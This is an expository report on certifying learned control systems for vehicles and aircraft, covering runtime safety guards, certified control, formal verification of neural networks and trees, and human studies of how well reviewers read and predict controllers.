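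*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes when the monitor switches to the safe controller. The designer identifies a safe region, which contains no collisions or other unacceptable states. The recovery region is a smaller area within it, made up of the states from which the safe controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches when the system reaches the edge of the recovery region.

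Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 34 metres from a stationary lorry. Its safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the guard runs every 0.1 seconds. One cycle goes like this:

1. The sensors report the speed and the gap.
2. The network proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.
3. The monitor predicts the result. After 0.1 seconds the car would be travelling at 20.1 metres per second, 32 metres from the lorry.
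4. The monitor calculates the distance the safe controller would then need to stop, which is 20.1² / (2 × 6), or about 33.7 metres. This is more than 32, so it rejects the proposal.
5. The safe controller brakes. From the current state it needs 33.3 metres, so the car stops about 70 centimetres from the lorry.

The monitor can return control to the network once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

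The reviewer can check this guard without reading the network, and TR 5469's usage levels already allow for this arrangement. But the guarantee depends on the numbers used. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop and hits the lorry. A sensor that overstates the gap by a metre also causes a collision. The designer can add a margin for such errors, but the guard will then intervene earlier and more often.

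Shielding is a broader term for overriding actions that would break a safety condition. The override can be partial. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), about spacecraft software, contrasts switching with guards that use optimisation to modify the proposed command. In the example above, a guard that made the smallest safe change would brake at about 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, and would check again 0.1 seconds later.

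### Guards in flight

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a software guard on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The guard repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and checks that the path ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe. As the margin shrinks, the guard mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, up to giving the backup full control. Like BlendRL, it uses a weight between 0 and 1, but a reviewer can check the calculation that sets this weight.

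In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them. Because a person was flying, the tests don't show how the guard would work with a neural network.

Neural networks have flown the same aircraft while an older system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, this core system stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the project team then made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft flew mock dogfights within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16.

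The strongest practical argument for a guard is that retraining the network does not invalidate a proof about the guard, as long as the guard, the aircraft and the assumptions about them stay the same. A review body that approves a network based on tests may have to start again after each retraining.

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. The company said this proved that such agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time", according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). A guard can monitor and control an agent, but it doesn't make the network itself easier to understand, so reviewers need other evidence for that.

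### Three demands on a monitor

An aircraft's guard can read altitude and speed from instruments. A car's guard has to know what is on the road, and many systems find this out with large neural networks. Jackson and colleagues argue that ordinary guards therefore struggle to meet three demands at once in a self-driving car:

- A monitor should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for a mathematical proof or exhaustive testing.
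- It should be tolerant, intervening only when the proposed action is a real risk.
- It should be sensitive, preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions instead of only making them less severe.

A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. Meeting both demands seems to require sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

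In snow, a laser scanner (LiDAR) receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from obstacles. A simple monitor that brakes after a few nearby reflections will stop for snow, while one that requires many may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve this, but a reviewer would then have to verify that software too.

Existing road systems also fail to meet at least one requirement. Automatic emergency braking, already in many cars, uses radar to detect when the car in front is too close, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

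### Making the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, propose that the untrusted main controller should find the evidence that its action is safe and that a small trusted monitor should only check it. They call this certified control. It relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For driving ahead in snow, one cycle works as follows:

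1. The LiDAR measures the distance to many points and signs its readings cryptographically, so that no other software can alter them unnoticed.
2. The main controller discards the points that it takes for snow because they have few neighbours.
3. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the remaining points in rows, the outline of the lane and the car's stopping distance.
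4. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the spaces between them are small enough.
5. If the certificate passes, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

A laser reflection from 50 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam on its way there. If such reflections cover the lane densely, no obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps between them can be closer than the stopping distance. The controller cannot make up reflections, and if it leaves out those from a real obstacle, the remaining ones no longer cover the lane.

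The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. When the researchers made the controller wrongly discard plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches, the monitor detected the hole and rejected the certificate.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the controller's snow-filtering software, although about 95% of those 2,162 belonged to two general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. They used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. A reviewer still has to trust the scanner, the brakes and the low-level control software, but not the snow filter.

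The certificate doesn't identify objects, so the monitor treats a paper bag like a falling rock of the same size. The monitor can also miss a tall, thin pole or a slanting branch. A bug in the main controller can produce a bad certificate on an empty road, and the resulting emergency stop may be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the main controller's designers can justify its actions with a logical argument. An end-to-end network doesn't produce such evidence, so its developer would have to build a separate component to produce it.

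### What guards cost and what they miss

Interventions by a Simplex guard can be rare. In three test runs, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recorded an average of one takeover per run, the longest lasting 1.05 seconds, and the maximum sideways deviation stayed below the 1-metre limit. Three runs are too few to establish a rate. A recovery region that engineers calculate entirely in advance has to be conservative, which causes needless takeovers, while calculating it during operation takes computing power that small machines may lack. The paper's method therefore does the hard analysis in advance and constructs the region for the current situation during operation. It also uses several safe controllers, because each can recover from different states.

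Checking a network's perception can have greater drawbacks. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) applied the MIT idea to three railway shunting signs, one meaning stop and the other two safe passage. The signs look alike except for the angle of a pattern. A neural network finds a sign, and a checker measures the angle with conventional image processing. The table shows results for networks of three sizes on 43,638 signs in artificially generated images.

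| Network | Correct detections, without and with the checker | False detections, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25,514 → 21,714 | 4,597 → 2 |
| Middle | 26,790 → 22,831 | 3,545 → 3 |
| Largest | 22,728 → 20,460 | 5,944 → 0 |

The checker removed almost every false detection but also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct ones. The train can wait if the checker wrongly rejects a "clear" sign, but it must not treat the track as clear after a wrongly rejected stop sign, so the review body needs to know what happens after a rejection. The checker also can't recover signs that the networks missed, and even without the checker the networks found only 52 to 61% of all signs. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, so time was less of a problem.

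A guard that relies on the same faulty sensors as the network may barely help. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones that had to stay 100 metres apart while interference distorted their satellite positions. They compared two remedies, both of which first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted readings. One was a conventional guard that overrode the network's choice to slow down, hold speed or accelerate if that choice broke a safety formula, and it made a negligible difference. The other fed the worst-case positions to the network and did not override its choice, which reduced near-collisions by 90%.

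Zongo and Wei conclude that a network with learned safety behaviour can respond better than a hand-written formula. However, their guard could only change the drone's speed and looked only one second ahead, so one with more options might do better. The result is also difficult for a review body, because the remedy that worked leaves the final decision to a network that nobody can read.

Guards can also hide faults in the controllers they supervise, as the emergency system did in Motional's test with the cyclist. A review body should therefore ask for a log of every intervention, including the action the network had proposed.

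When several guarded machines share a road or airspace, approving each guard separately may not be enough, because a guard that brakes one car hard can create an emergency for the car behind. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which every machine runs its own guard. It notes that proving safety is then substantially harder because the proof must also cover how the machines interact.

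## Checking a controller by computation

Engineers can often prove things about the controller itself, as they can about a simple guard. In a verification query, a reviewer states a range of inputs and a limit on the output. Software then either proves that the output stays within the limit for every input in the range or returns an input for which it doesn't. A single query covers infinitely many states, and the reviewer doesn't have to understand the controller to ask it.

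### A query worked by hand

Consider a small braking tree with three leaves, with gaps in metres, speeds in metres per second and accelerations in metres per second squared:

- If the gap is under 10, acceleration = −4.
- Otherwise, if the speed is over 25, acceleration = −1.
- Otherwise, acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 0.2 × speed.

The query is whether the acceleration always stays at or below 1 when the gap is between 5 and 12 and the speed is between 0 and 30. The tree's two questions divide this rectangle of states into three smaller ones:

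| Gap | Speed | Acceleration | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 0 to 30 | −4 | −4 |
| 10 to 12 | 25 to 30 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 to 25 | 0.1 × gap − 0.2 × speed | 1.2 |

The formula in the last row rises with the gap and falls with speed, so its highest value is 1.2, at a gap of 12 metres and a speed of 0. The check therefore fails. The software also returns this state as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the controller once.

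Random tests could easily miss this fault. The acceleration exceeds 1 only at gaps over 10 metres and speeds under 1 metre per second, in a triangle that makes up 1/210 of the rectangle. A set of 100 random test states would miss the triangle entirely 62% of the time. If the developer caps the formula at 1, the same calculation proves that the limit holds throughout the range.

Paleja and colleagues show how the work grows with the size of the tree. Suppose a tree has n questions and the controller receives d measurements. The software starts at the top with the full range of every measurement. Each question narrows one range, so every leaf ends up with a box of states. To find the highest output of a linear rule in its box, the software takes the top of the range for each measurement with a positive gain and the bottom for each one with a negative gain. This takes d steps per leaf, and there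 are n + 1 leaves, so the total work grows in proportion to n × d, or O(nd). A tree with 1,023 questions and eight measurements needs about 8,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

This shortcut works only if each question tests a single measurement. The leaves of an oblique tree cover regions with sloping sides, so the software has to solve a small optimisation problem for each leaf. This is slower but still practical, because there is only one region per leaf.

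### The same kind of query on a neural network

When the software fixes each ReLU neuron as on (above zero) or off (zero), the network becomes a single linear rule that is easy to check, as in each case of the two-neuron cruise controller. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, while a tree with n questions has only n + 1 leaves. A network with 20 neurons can therefore have up to about a million cases to check, while a tree with 20 questions has 21.

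*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks of this kind among its test problems. Each input represents a statement that is true (1) or false (0). Half of the network calculates whether a formula about these statements holds, and the other half detects inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

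*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring interpretability by the amount of computation that verification needs. In Kohler and colleagues' summary of the argument, the computation needed to verify an MLP grows exponentially with its number of parameters, so controllers that need less computation to check count as more interpretable. This is a reasonable measure of how easily software can check a controller, but a poor measure of how easily people can read it. For example, a computer can quickly search Bastani and colleagues' tree for the running robot, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a committee to read.

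The exponential cost is also a worst case. Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by a method called branch and bound, which is short enough to follow by hand on the two-neuron cruise controller:

- neuron 1 = max(0, d + 0.2v + 3)
- neuron 2 = max(0, 0.5d − 0.3v + 1)
- acceleration = neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 2

Here d is the actual gap minus the desired gap, and v is the speed of the car ahead minus the controlled car's speed. Suppose both lie between −2 and 2, and we want to check whether the acceleration always stays at or below 2.5.

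1. The software calculates bounds for each neuron. The weighted sum in neuron 1 lies between 0.6 and 5.4, so this neuron is always on, which eliminates two of the four cases. The sum in neuron 2 lies between −0.6 and 2.6, so it can be on or off.
2. It combines the bounds. The acceleration can't exceed 5.4 − 0 − 2 = 3.4. This is too loose to prove the limit, but it isn't a counterexample either, because no single state puts neuron 1 at 5.4 and neuron 2 at zero.
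3. It branches on neuron 2. If the neuron is on, the acceleration is 0.5d + 0.5v, which is at most 2. If it is off, d can be at most 0.6v − 2, which keeps the acceleration at or below 0.6.

The output stays below 2.5 in both branches, so the software has proved the property. In a larger network, tight bounds can determine the states of many neurons at once and let the software finish checking a branch without splitting it further.

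A query can also expose this network's dangerous fault, which is hard to see in the weights. The query checks whether the car always brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more when it is approaching the car ahead at 10 metres per second and is between 2 and 10 metres too close. A verifier would show that it does not, and could return the state in which the car is 8 metres too close and brakes at only 2 metres per second squared.

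### What verifiers can handle

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues then checked 45 networks of 300 neurons each that formed an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Their method treats the network as a set of equations and considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary.

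Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The property being checked held in 139 queries and failed in 47.

The field has also grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table shows its results on four sets that concern control.

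| Task | Parameters per network | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft from images | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |

The taxiing proof covers only the images that an image-generating network can produce, not every possible camera image. The researchers put this network in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The proof doesn't show how closely the generated images resemble a real taxiway.

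A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters concerned only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, whereas a safety certificate has to hold in every state of the system. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 queries on a set of image classifiers that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

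Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to verify small neural-network controllers. For each task, they generated 500 queries by choosing random ranges of states and actions, then asked whether any state in the first range led to an action in the second. They recorded times only when the answer was no, the answer that would show a controller is safe. Verification time rose exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to calculate by hand, though none had more than 16 × 16 units. The researchers left out trees because these need different software and the times would not be comparable, so the test doesn't measure how much faster trees are to verify. Random ranges also rarely correspond to real dangers, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem.

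A review body also has to consider whether the verifier itself is correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one established tool and 58 from another as incorrect or lacking the required counterexample. The competition's winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, had none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists depends on the tool being correct. The organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that other software can check. Until verifiers do, a committee can ask the developer to run two independent tools.

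Rounding causes a smaller problem. Many verifiers model the controller with exact arithmetic, but the computer in the car rounds every result, so a state very close to the limit may fail on the road despite passing in the proof. A developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.99 instead of 1.

### From one output to safety over time

The queries so far concern a single output, and a car whose controller passes them can still crash. Suppose the car with the three-leaf braking tree is travelling at 20 metres per second, 12 metres from a stationary lorry. The tree never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the lorry without breaking the limit on acceleration.

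To prove that the car won't crash, the software needs a model of how the gap and speed change, and it has to follow the controller and car together through many steps. Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of starting states. Suppose the car starts 10 to 12 metres from a stationary obstacle at 5 to 6 metres per second, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The tree's acceleration then lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After one step, the gap is between about 9.4 and 11.5 metres and the speed is between 4.98 and 6.02. The tree brakes at 4 when the gap is under 10 metres, so the software splits the set at that point and continues with both parts. If no part includes a gap of zero at any time, the car can't hit the obstacle during the period analysed.

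The sets usually include some states that the car can't reach. For example, only a car that started at 6 metres per second can have a gap of 9.4 metres, but the ranges above also combine that gap with a speed of 4.98 metres per second. The extra states don't invalidate a proof, since it then covers more than it needs to. But the excess can grow with every step until the set includes a collision that could never happen, and the software then can't determine whether the controller is safe.

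*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 metres per second. Another car, about 80 to 100 metres ahead, suddenly starts to brake. All four tools proved within four seconds of computing time that the controlled car stays at least 10 metres behind, plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. But the proofs cover only the first 5 seconds. According to the model's equations, the car ahead is then still travelling at about 23 metres per second, so the proofs don't show what happens if that car brakes to a standstill.

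Other problems were much harder. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, one tool took half a minute and another almost an hour. A third succeeded only after its developers cut the range of starting states to a hundredth of its width in each varying dimension. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem for the full range of starting states, although simulations suggested that the controller was safe. The networks in these problems have at most 1,000 neurons, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can check on their own.

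The choice of training method can make a controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues describe two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained in the usual way and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The verdict also depends on the model's assumptions, as the earlier examples of linear controllers showed, and a certifier who reads only "verified" would miss them. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates the motor every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which assumes continuous updates, found a violation with the same weights. In a problem about collision warnings for an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the warnings prevent a near-collision if the pilot always responds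 with the middle acceleration allowed. The same tools found a near-collision if the pilot always responds in the worst way allowed.

### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A certificate can prove safety or stability without following the system step by step. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and the proof shows how that number can change.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In the stable linear example, where each step multiplies the error x by 0.7, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.49. A suitable function is harder to find for a nonlinear system, and it may work only in a limited region around the target.

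A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters a forbidden region. For a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared behind a stationary lorry, a suitable function is

B = gap − speed² / 12

because speed²/12 is the distance the car needs to stop. The proof has three parts:

1. B is zero or more in every permitted starting state.
2. B is negative in every collision.
3. No step of the controller and car together takes B from zero or more to below zero.

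If all three hold, the car never hits the lorry. In the earlier example of a guard, B is about 0.7 when the safe controller takes over. Full braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so B stays constant and the car stops about 70 centimetres from the lorry.

The third part concerns only one step, so an ordinary verifier can check it once the developer combines the controller, model and certificate into one calculation. The certificates for control tasks in the 2026 competition took this form and were neural networks. The certificate held in six of the 12 queries, and the other six had a counterexample. A learned certificate therefore doesn't prove anything until it has been checked.

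The drone problems used a Lyapunov function, and two tools settled all 80. To keep the calculation simple, however, the problems used a small neural network that approximates the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply only to that approximation. Extending them to the drone requires bounding the difference between the network and the drone, and showing that the Lyapunov function still falls despite it.

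### What a proof leaves open

A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong property. With its formula capped at 1, the three-leaf tree passes the query about acceleration. But with a gap of 12 metres, it brakes at 3.8 metres per second squared at a speed of 25 and at only 1 at a speed of 26. The query does not check whether a faster car brakes at least as hard. Someone has to think of adding that check, which compares two states and can be written in the format that the verification competition introduced in 2026.

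The range in each query matters just as much. Before the developer added the cap, the tree would have passed a query with a limit of 1.5 for gaps of up to 12 metres. At a gap of 100 metres, the same formula gives a stationary car an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which few cars can reach. A reviewer should therefore compare the range in each query with the full range that the sensors can report, and ask what the controller does outside the queried range.

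A proof about how the tree responds to sensor readings may not hold for the actual gap if the sensor is wrong. If the sensor can overstate the gap by a metre, the reviewer can check whether the tree brakes at every reading up to 11 metres, not just up to 10. This tree doesn't, so the developer has to raise the threshold.

Paleja and colleagues instead look for the smallest change in the readings that pushes the output out of its permitted range. In the original tree, a car at 3 metres per second with a 12-metre gap accelerates at 0.6. Both readings would have to be wrong by about 1.3 units to raise this above 1, and an engineer can compare that margin with the sensors' accuracy. Like raising a threshold, this check helps only with errors that have a known maximum.

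### A proved network or a readable program

If a committee's main concern is that a controller might accelerate at short gaps, the committee has stronger evidence for a neural network proven never to do so than for a page of readable code that nobody has verified. People overlook faults when they read, and tests can miss them too, as happened with Bastani and colleagues' small Pong tree.

The program has the advantage over a network when the committee can't list the dangers in advance. Marton and colleagues read a tree and discovered that it had no rule for finding its goal, a fault few people would have thought to query. Anyone who reads the three-leaf tree is likely to wonder why it brakes less at speeds over 25. A network could have the same fault and still pass every query on the committee's list.

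Proofs are also easier to redo after an update than reviews done by reading the program. Retraining a network invalidates the old proof, but the developer can run the same queries on the new weights, often within minutes. If a program is substantially rewritten, reviewers have to read it again from the start.

A committee should rarely have to accept readable code without a proof. If a program has no loops and uses only linear conditions and formulas, software can unfold it into a tree, and checking a tree of moderate size takes less than a second. Loops, stored values and functions such as sines make the check harder, but a developer whose short program has none of these has little excuse for omitting the proof.

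## Whether people can read and predict these controllers

The case for a readable program over a proved network depends on reviewers noticing faults that nobody thought to query. Only experiments with people can test whether they do, and these are expensive. Kohler and colleagues give the cost as a reason for measuring a controller's size and running time in place of human judgement. Ringer and Tokic write that human studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural networks, but one of the two works they cite is an essay in which Lipton reports no experiment and warns that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

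Five studies come closer to answering whether people can read and predict these controllers. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) tested trees that imitate how people schedule tasks. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of describing a simulated car's rules. The other three studies accompany the papers on hardened soft trees, ICCTs and INTERPRETER.

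| Study | Participants | What they read | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 people | A tree, a decision list and a simplified network for cart-pole | Worked out the action in five states, then rated each format |
| Paleja and colleagues, scheduling | 20 university students | A tree and a network | Worked out the outputs, then rated each format |
| Paleja and colleagues, driving | 34 people | A tree, the same tree as text, and a network | Worked out the car's acceleration and lane change in three states, then rated each format |
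| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 people online | One set of driving rules as a tree, ordinary text, simplified text or a program | Predicted the car's next actions without and then with the rules, then rated the format |
| Kohler and colleagues | 19 machine-learning practitioners | Four kinds of Pong controller | Rated them |

### Working out a single action

In all three studies that included a network, people did better with the tree than with the network. In the scheduling study, students got more outputs right with the tree and took less time. In the driving study, each person calculated six outputs per format. They got more right with the tree, were faster, and rated it as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. Silva and colleagues compared times and ratings but not accuracy. People were faster with both the tree and the decision list than with the network, and rated both more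 highly. All these differences are statistically significant.

This result is to be expected, because the trees take fewer steps to work through than the networks. With an eight-leaf tree, a person answers three questions and then reads off an action or works out a short formula. With even a tiny cruise-control network of two four-unit layers, the person has to use all 41 weights, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. The tree's advantage probably holds whenever the tree is small. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether people can understand a whole tree with hundreds of leaves.

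The cart-pole comparison gave the network an advantage, because Silva and colleagues simplified its weights and removed the nonlinear functions between its layers to spare participants the harder arithmetic. Without those functions, the network's layers reduce to a single linear rule. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

All four studies in which people predicted actions come from one research group, and Matthew Gombolay co-authored each. Three of them compared a network with a type of tree that the group had developed. The step count makes the results believable anyway, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the trees would be useful.

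A correct prediction also doesn't show that the person understood the controller. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) designed a study in which 50 people work out what a decision tree would do in four states of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with no neural network for comparison. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one printed example, feature 13 (6.81) is above its threshold of 0.81, feature 7 (0) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. A careful person could get every such question right without knowing whether the player is chasing a ghost or running from one. Qian and colleagues list giving the features a meaning as future work.

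### When the format matters

Paleja and colleagues also wrote out their driving tree as text, with one short paragraph for each leaf, expecting this to help people unfamiliar with trees. They found no significant difference between the text and the tree in accuracy, time or ratings. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it. People didn't improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first of three attempts, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first questions involved fewer cars. The tree's advantage over the network was similar on a ring road and on a motorway.

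However, a study of 34 people can reliably detect only fairly large differences. In the much larger study by Tambwekar and colleagues, the format did matter. Each participant watched four eight-second clips of a car on a motorway and chose its next actions from five options, then repeated the task with a description of the car's rules. In the second round, people who had the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people who had simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people who had ordinary text. The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of text. Paleja and colleagues' paragraphs followed the tree leaf by leaf, while Tambwekar and colleagues started from a description that a member of the public had written freely.

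Overall, people predicted better with the tree than with the simplified text, but they rated the text as more useful. People with little background in computing predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

The machine-learning practitioners in the INTERPRETER survey had the opposite preference. Kohler and colleagues asked them how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the controller used each input, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's Python program got the highest marks on all three questions. NUDGE's logic rules came second, ahead of SCoBots and INSIGHT, which produces long polynomial formulas. But these ratings are opinions, and Kohler and colleagues call the study limited. Counting how many practitioners spotted the Pong program's reliance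 on the opponent's height would have tested the third question better than asking them to rate their own ability.

A committee of engineers and lawyers should therefore get the controller in more than one format. Software should generate every version from the same file so that the versions stay consistent. Having members try a few predictions with each format would also be more useful than asking which one they like.

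Committees should also be wary of demonstrations. Before the prediction task, Tambwekar and colleagues showed each person a one-minute video in which the same controller drove the car either to the finish line or into a crash. People who had seen the car succeed reported a better attitude towards the description of the controller's rules, but which video people saw made no significant difference to their predictions.

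### Overlooking a mistake in plain view

The best evidence on whether transparency helps people catch mistakes comes from experiments with a model that estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The model was a linear rule, like the cruise-control formula, with either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded prediction. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between a tree and a separately trained network, which may differ in much more than form.

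For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the real price. People who saw the weights of the two-input model made the best guesses. Their lead over everyone else was large, about 0.9 standard deviations judging from the published test statistics. People who saw all eight weights made the worst guesses, worse even than those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but it came out the same way in the first two experiments. This matters to a review body because showing people every gain in a long linear rule can leave them with a poorer idea of what the rule does.

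The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, but it runs against the assumption that transparency helps people catch errors. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ clearly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

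The later experiments suggest why seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, and some easy ways to reduce the problem. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail had probably distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

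A reviewer of a controller could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer submits the cruise-control formula with a list of example states and the resulting accelerations. In one example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has an acceleration of 0.5 towards a stationary car 84 metres ahead. The reviewer gets 0.5 from the formula too and accepts the example, although the car should be braking hard. A reviewer who had written down "brake hard" before looking at the formula would be more likely to notice the problem.

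Professionals may well do better. The participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars, and their task was to estimate prices rather than find faults in the model. A control engineer with a week to look for faults would read the weights differently, but we don't know how much better the engineer would do.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure fault-finding directly by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes such a study with simulated cars on a motorway. The researchers created a faulty driver by combining an ordinary controller with a second one that either favoured the top lane or tried to hit other cars. Participants explored this driver's behaviour, formed a hypothesis about the fault and tried to verify it. Some could query the behaviour and get matching video clips, while others had a fixed video summary. According to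 *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of the study, the researchers chose the task because they expected repeated exploration to help. However, both groups watched behaviour rather than reading a controller's rules.

In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), 15 experts had 15 minutes to find five faults planted in a program that trains a controller. The faults came from real cases and lowered the return without crashing the program. This task is closer to code review, but the faults were in the training software, which could still produce a readable controller that looks tidy. The researchers also told participants that there were numerous faults. A certifier isn't told this, and may have approved the last ten controllers without finding anything wrong.

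The evidence that people find faults by reading a controller is mostly anecdotal. Marton et al. and Delfosse et al. found real faults in their trees, but they had built the controllers, knew the games well and had as much time as they liked. Researchers also have little reason to publish the faults they missed.

### What a study of a real committee would have to measure

Predicting one action is a small part of what a committee does. Its members also have to judge the controller's behavior across its whole operating range, agree on a verdict and later review changes. Each of these tasks needs its own measure of performance.

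| Committee's task | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Finding dangerous faults | The share of planted faults the committee finds, and how often it reports a fault in a sound controller |
| Judging a whole range | Its answers to questions such as "can the car ever accelerate at gaps under 10 metres?", with a verifier supplying the correct ones |
| Reaching a decision | How often it approves a dangerous controller or rejects a safe one, and how confident it is each time |
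| Working as a group | Whether faults that single members noted beforehand make it into the group's verdict |
| Reviewing an update | Whether it notices a small edit that changes the controller's behaviour |

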